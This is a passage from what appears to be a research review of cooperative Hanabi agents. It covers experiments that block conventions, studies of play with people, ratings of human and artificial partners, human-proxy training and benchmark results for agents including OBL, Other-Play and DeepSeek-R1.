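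When the researchers forbade all plays of cards known only by colour, the agent could no longer postpone them. The score fell by 5.77 points, and the convention gap, the margin by which the success rate of plays exceeds their literal odds, shrank from 21.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The agent discarded more and mainly played cards that hints had fully identified. These two masks had no random control, so some of both losses may come from ordinary disruption. Even so, the agent clearly depends on being able to act on a colour hint at some point.

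Level 2 agents lost 1.21 points when the researchers blocked their immediate responses. After the block, 2.5% of their plays were cards known only by colour and played two or three actions after the hint, compared with 16.7% for level 5 agents. Level 5 agents are therefore better able to use the convention later if they miss the first opportunity.

### Blocking several conventions at once

Fukushima and Puphal also sorted plays into finer categories, using details such as the partner's last action, the hints the card had received and its position in the hand. They then blocked the eight categories that contributed most to the convention gap, one at a time and all together. The largest category made up 12.6% of plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, and the remaining 0.12 could be due to chance.

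The eight separate losses add up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points, which is 1.08 more than that sum when calculated before rounding (95% interval 0.72 to 1.47). The natural explanation is that an agent blocked from playing a card in one situation can often play it in another, so it loses much more when several alternatives disappear at once. Delayed plays support this. Plays of colour-only cards two or three actions after the hint rose from 1.5% of all plays to 5.9% when only the largest category was blocked, and to 16.3% when all eight were blocked.

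The figures 1.84 and 0.77 both include the effect of random blocking. After subtracting it, the eight separate effects add up to a gain of 0.07 points, while the joint loss is still 0.81. However, the joint mask blocked more plays than any of the random masks, so the researchers had to extrapolate the loss from equally frequent random blocking. If disruption grows faster than they assumed, substitution explains less of the difference. The agents had no chance to adapt to the blocking, and retraining would probably reduce all of these losses.

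A convention that the agent uses often can therefore look important even if removing it barely hurts the agent's performance, because other plays can carry the same information. This also limits what researchers could learn from a single successful probe, since removing one trace of a belief from a network might not change the agent's play if the network can recover the same information elsewhere.

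The experiments do not test for partner beliefs, because a mask changes what a player can do, not what either player thinks the other believes. The delayed plays show that the effect of a hint persists in the acting player's network. The network might store an estimate that the green card is a 2, or only a tendency to play that card when it can. Neither would require the network to represent its partner's beliefs.

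Blocking only one player comes closer to a useful test. It lowered the score by 0.92 points and reduced the blocked player's convention gap from 22.0 to 15.5 percentage points, while the partner's gap hardly changed, from 20.6 to 20.1. The partner hints at a playable card and then sees that the blocked player does not play it. A partner who represents the other player's belief has reason to suspect that the hint was misunderstood, and might repeat it or add the rank. But an agent could also have learned in training to repeat hints that get no response. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare cases in which the partner sees the same failure to play but has different evidence about whether the hint was understood.

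## Play with people and with imitations of people

People bring conventions to Hanabi that they have picked up from other players and from everyday conversation, so they test an agent in ways that partners from another training run cannot. But experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have run only a few and have mostly tested agents with human proxies instead. The experiments with people measured the team's score, the person's opinion of the agent, or both, and the two measures often give different results.

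### Scores with human partners

The researchers who developed Other-Play, which trains agents with randomly relabelled partners, also tested it with people in 2020. Each participant played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports average scores of 15.8 with Other-Play and 9.2 with the self-play agent, which it lists as the simplified action decoder (SAD) with its auxiliary task.

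The two methods differed by only 1.4 points in cross-play, leaving out the worst run of each, but by 6.6 points when playing with people. Separate runs of the self-play agent evidently share habits that people do not. The experiment was small, though, with only two shuffled decks, and it did not account for the participants' experience.

Two earlier groups had tested hand-written agents that draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is cooperative. Markus Eger and colleagues built an agent called Intentional in 2017, and Claire Liang and colleagues built one in 2019 that relies on implicature, the meaning a speaker conveys without stating it. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes intentional agents as combining an explicit mental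 model of the human player with conventions that people use. Eger's and Liang's agents both averaged about 15 points with people, in experiments with hundreds of participants.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional (hand-written) | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Implicature agent (hand-written) | 18.9 | about 15 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 15.8 |

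Siu and colleagues collected these figures from experiments with different participants, decks and conditions, so small differences in the last column mean little. But the contrast between Intentional and SAD is too large to dismiss. Intentional scored more than 11 points lower than SAD when each played with a copy of itself, but almost 6 points higher when each played with people. Intentional also scored higher with people than with its own copy, probably because it chooses hints to suggest an action, and people look for suggestions in the hints they receive while Intentional does not.

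Liang and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought their partner was human. Fukushima and colleagues report that, across 246 completed surveys, 41% of the people who played with the implicature agent thought it was human, compared with 24% for an entropy-based baseline agent. This was the only significant result that Liang and colleagues reported from their survey questions. It suggests that the agent's play looked human, but not that people trusted it more or worked better with it.

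A fair comparison with human teams depends on the teams chosen. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* gives an average of 17 points for pairs on hanab.live, and the 425 games that Fukushima and Puphal later collected from the same site averaged 18.52. A score of 15.8 is not far below these averages.

### Good scores with an unpopular partner

Siu and colleagues tested whether people would also prefer Other-Play, which was designed for unfamiliar partners, to the hand-written program SmartBot. Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each agent, in varying order and without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

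The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), although an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and felt that they understood it better and that it understood them better. Only the question about mental effort had no clear winner. The comments suggest that this was because some people found Other-Play undemanding once they had given up on it. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

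Some participants strongly preferred SmartBot even though they scored well with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

The difference was larger among experienced players. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced ones did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Beginners have fewer conventions for an agent to violate, and Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do when a partner's moves are hard to interpret.

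Off-belief learning (OBL) did better on both counts in a larger experiment. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues recruited 241 people, who each played four games with one agent and four with another. The first game of each set was practice. The eight agents were a random player, the hand-written programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, levels 1, 2 and 4 of OBL, Other-Play, and Any-Play, whose training adds a reward for diversity. Participants answered six questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers summed the answers into one teamwork rating.

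The OBL agents received some of the highest ratings and scored more with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. In a mixed pool of Hanabi agents, however, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and Any-Play 16.1, compared with 13.5 for level 4 of OBL. An agent can evidently play well with a wide range of programs but not with people, particularly if many programs in the pool were trained in similar ways.

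Participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly this time, so the strong preference from 2021 did not clearly recur. This may be because only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and the less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

Across all agents except the random one, the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Siu and colleagues found that some measurements from games between programs, including how varied an agent's actions were, predicted the ratings better. But each of these measurements has a single value per agent, so the comparison rests on seven agents however many people rate them. That is enough to suggest ideas about what people like, but it is weak evidence for choosing between those ideas.

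The researchers also gave participants a button to press when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the agent's card plays that people flagged, 43% were of cards the agent already knew to be unplayable. An agent may have a reason for such a move. The Bayesian action decoder (BAD), for example, sometimes misplayed a card to pass on information, but a person who doesn't know what the misplay means sees only a lost life.

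### Ratings of human and artificial partners

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, included a human partner in the comparison. They had 94 students play two games each with another person, with a hand-written agent called Piers, and with a version of Rainbow, the Q-learning agent, that had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers. The rules that Piers follows come from human play. Participants then rated each partner on scales from 1 to 6:

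| Partner | Cooperativity of the partner | Sense of being a team |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Participants rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner, and the difference on the full teamwork scale was not significant. They rated Rainbow much lower than both. Participants learned whether a partner was human after the games but before giving their ratings, so their views about machines may have influenced the comparison between Piers and a person. Those views cannot easily explain the much larger difference between Piers and Rainbow, since both are programs.

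One question was nearly about partner beliefs. Participants rated whether they felt that the partner could realise the two players had different approaches to reaching the goal. Human partners averaged 3.4, their lowest rating on the 15 cooperativity questions, while Piers averaged 3.1 and Rainbow 2.5. Participants were less confident in this answer than in their others, and the answers fitted poorly with the rest, so Attig and colleagues removed the question from the scale. Two games are probably too few for a player to tell whether a partner, even a human one, has noticed a difference in approach.

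Attig and colleagues ran the study to develop questionnaires, and they leave connecting the ratings with objective measures, such as task performance, to later research. The results add to the evidence that people prefer partners with familiar habits, but not to the evidence on scores.

### Conventions that people teach one another

Many players on hanab.live use the H-Group conventions, a system that the site's community publishes and teaches. According to the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the system is a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy, and players combine them differently depending on their skill. Some human conventions are simple, such as discarding the oldest unhinted card, while others are harder to guess, such as the finesse, in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play a different one.

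These are conventions in David Lewis's full sense, which includes the players' expectations about one another. They also reduce the need to study a new partner. Fukushima and Puphal measured a convention gap, the margin by which plays succeeded more often than their literal odds. It was 26.2 percentage points for human pairs overall and 22.1 for pairs who had hardly played together in the sample, and the margins of error overlap. Most of what these players read into a hint therefore seems to come from the shared system rather than from experience with a particular partner.

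An H-Group player has beliefs about what a partner will conclude from a hint. But in routine situations the player can assume that any member of the community will draw the same conclusion, much as an agent assumes that its partner shares its policy. This makes human play a less straightforward standard for partner modelling than it may seem.

### Training a human proxy

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces people with proxies that other researchers can test their agents against repeatedly. Its designers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played by people who follow the H-Group conventions and trained two proxies for each number of players.

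They began with behavioural cloning, in which a recurrent network learns to predict a person's action from everything that person had observed. A clone can play well as long as the game resembles the records it was trained on, but a mistake can lead it into positions that are rare in those records. Human records make this problem worse because they contain few bad games. Bard and colleagues noticed that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

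The designers then improved each clone through self-play with independent PPO. Self-play alone could have replaced the human conventions with new ones, so they added a penalty for departing from the clone. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ as the ordinary training loss, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid \tau^i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau^i)\big)$$

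Here $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy's policy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its action probabilities are from the clone's after the history $\tau^i$. The penalty is largest when the proxy gives a low probability to an action that the clone considers likely. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the proxy learns purely from self-play, to 1, where it only imitates the clone. Proxies that the designers trained without the penalty were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

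Refinement raised the two-player proxies' self-play averages to 22.55 and 22.97 points, 3 and 4 points above those of their clones. The clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the proxies did so in 0.1% or fewer. With three players, the clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, but the refined proxies averaged about 21 points.

### Checking that the proxies play like people

The designers first paired the proxies with the original clones. The pairs usually either coordinated very well or failed completely, and their median scores were high. This suggests that refinement kept the conventions the clones had learned, though it does not test whether the clones learned them correctly.

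They also measured how well the proxies predicted human moves in games left out of training. The two-player proxies ranked the person's actual move first 63% of the time and in their top four 95% of the time. Their accuracy was 3 and 8 percentage points below that of the clones, so refinement made them somewhat less like people.

The final check compared people and proxies on two statistics. People knew, on average, 44% of the colour and rank information about the cards they played, and the proxies knew 43% and 44%. When a hint token was available, people used it on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%. These close matches don't show which conventions a player follows. A player who always plays cards after colour hints and one who always plays them after rank hints could have identical statistics and still keep misreading each other.

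### Results of the hosted test

The designers keep the proxies on a server and do not release them, so nobody can train an agent directly against them. Researchers register an experiment in advance and receive a key for 1,000 games. During those games, their agent sees only what a player in its seat would see. An optional second part measures how well the agent predicts human moves. For training, the designers released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, a small fraction of the full collection.

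The challenge began with these two-player results. Prediction error is the average cross-entropy on human moves, so lower is better.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | released games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
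| Clone refined by self-play | released games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions in its prompt | none | 9.91 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Clone | released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *Human proxies with each other* | *full collection* | *22.76* | *23* | *0.54* |
| *Best response to a clone* | *full collection* | *22.59* | *23* | *5.00* |

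Fictitious co-play trains an agent to cooperate with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. The agents in the last two rows are reference points because they had access to the full collection of games.

OBL averaged within 1.7 points of the proxies' own average without training on any human games. This was also far above the 16.76 it averaged with Clone Bot, the earlier human proxy. Clone Bot was trained on games from a different website and was not refined, so the improvement may come from conventions closer to OBL's, a steadier partner, or both.

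Half of Other-Play's games scored 19 or more, but its mean was only 13.91, which suggests that a sizeable minority ended in a third failed play. The self-play agent represents its method poorly because it comes from a single training run and its network has no memory, whereas OBL uses a recurrent network. The table is therefore better evidence about these agents than about their training methods.

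Predicting what people do and cooperating with them were very different skills. The clone trained on the released games had the lowest prediction error of any agent limited to those games, but it averaged 2.12 points. The best response to that clone averaged 19.41 points with a prediction error of 10.82. An agent that gave equal probability to 20 possible actions would have an error of about 3, so the best-response agent often gave very low probability to the move the person actually made. It had learned to play with someone who follows the H-Group conventions without playing like such a person itself.

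### A language model as a partner

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, received the state of the game in words and had no special training for Hanabi. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions to its prompt raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91. Each average comes from only 100 games, instead of 1,000. But every score lies between 0 and 25, so the standard error of each average is at most about 1.25 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

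The model scored zero in at least half of its games even with the conventions in its prompt, so being told a convention is evidently not enough to apply it reliably over a game of more than 60 turns. With three players, the two versions averaged 14.38 and 14.62 points, and the description made almost no difference. Both scored higher than any other agent without access to the full collection. That comparison did not include OBL because the designers had no trained three-player version.

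Much stronger language models have appeared since, so DeepSeek-R1's scores are a poor guide to what newer models could do. The newer models that Hayler and colleagues tested often wrongly assumed that their partner was following a human convention. The same assumption could help with a proxy that does follow human conventions.

### How well the proxies represent people

The designers acknowledge that the decisive test of the proxies is direct play with people, which they leave for future work. A score of 21.04 measures how well an agent plays with two related networks that imitate one community. The released two-player games average 23.37 points and none scored below 13, so they represent unusually successful play. Fukushima and Puphal collected 425 games from the same site without selecting for high scores, and those averaged almost 5 points less. An agent that plays well with the proxies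 might do considerably worse with beginners, or with experienced players who never learned the H-Group system.

The proxies' networks do not change during testing, but their behaviour depends on the history of the game. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* says that after an unexpected action, a proxy will account for its partner using a different convention. The training gives little reason to expect this, because the human games came from people who shared the same system and the refinement took place in self-play. The proxies therefore had few chances to learn how a player with different conventions behaves.

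People can also lose trust in a bad partner and then change their effort or strategy, as the participants who gave up on Other-Play did. Siu and colleagues point out in their 2025 study that proxies trained on human games are unlikely to reproduce this response. A proxy has no record of earlier games with a partner, so its play cannot become more cautious from one game to the next.

### What a clone may lose

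In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal tested which conventions clones retain. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and a control clone on a similar number of games played by level 5 of OBL. Both clones played too badly with copies of themselves to be measured, so the researchers paired each with the original level 5 agent for 500 games and examined only the clone's plays.

| Convention gap, in percentage points | People | Human clone with level 5 |
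|---|---|---|
| Played after a colour hint that touched another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Played after a rank hint that touched another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The human clone kept the most common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint touched that card, its advantage over the literal odds was 59.9 points, about the same as the 56.8 for level 5 itself. But in the situations that distinguish human play, this advantage disappeared or reversed. When the clone played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time, although there were few such plays.

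Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to a shortage of training examples, since each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1% of the released games. The control clone kept most of the structure of level 5's play, which indicates that cloning works when examples are plentiful.

The choice of partner could also explain the human clone's failed plays. Level 5 almost never uses a hint about one card to recommend another. Even if the human clone had learned the finesse perfectly, it would misread some of level 5's ordinary hints as finesses and play a different card, and those plays would tend to fail. The control does not rule this out, since the clone of level 5 played with the agent whose conventions it had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the human clone's rarer plays go wrong with level 5, but it cannot fully distinguish a forgotten convention from one applied to the wrong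 partner.

The challenge's own proxies may have kept more, because they learned from a far larger collection of games. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of level 5 became more faithful as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000, but they did not measure the challenge's proxies. If those proxies do use finesses, OBL probably misreads some, which could explain part of the 1.7-point gap between OBL and the proxies' own average.

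### Matching conventions without modelling the partner

People felt that SmartBot understood them, although it treats every partner as another SmartBot. Its rules include common human conventions, so its hints and responses usually made sense to the participants. A person's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence that an agent represents what that person believes.

The best-response agent scored more than 3 points higher when the same method trained it with a clone of the full collection of human games instead of a clone of the released games. That brought it within 0.2 points of the proxies' average with each other. The additional games gave it a more accurate version of the proxies' conventions to train with. The method did not require it to represent a partner's beliefs, and it had only one kind of partner to learn.

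OBL learned without human games, but some of its conventions resemble human ones. Fukushima and Puphal found that when people play a card immediately after a colour hint, they succeed 40.9 percentage points more often than the literal odds predict, almost exactly the same margin as level 5. The agent may have arrived at the most useful human convention by building on literal hints. This would explain its success with the proxies without assuming that it infers their beliefs.

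There is better evidence that modelling a listener can help. In the games that Eger and colleagues recorded, the cards people played were about equally risky with every agent, judged only by the literal information in hints. But according to Fukushima and colleagues, people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent called Outer, which does not reason about intent, and as little as 14.4% with agents that do. Those agents choose a hint by considering what the person will do after hearing it. However, they use the same hand-written account of how people read hints for every teammate, so they model a typical listener and do not learn how a particular teammate differs.

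In the existing experiments, people seem to have done most of the adapting. Scores in the 2021 study rose between the first set of three games and the second, and Siu and colleagues interpret the rise as participants adjusting their play. To test whether an agent can adjust too, researchers could ask two groups of people to use green hints in opposite ways, have the agent play several games with each person, and check whether it learns to interpret the hint differently depending on the person.
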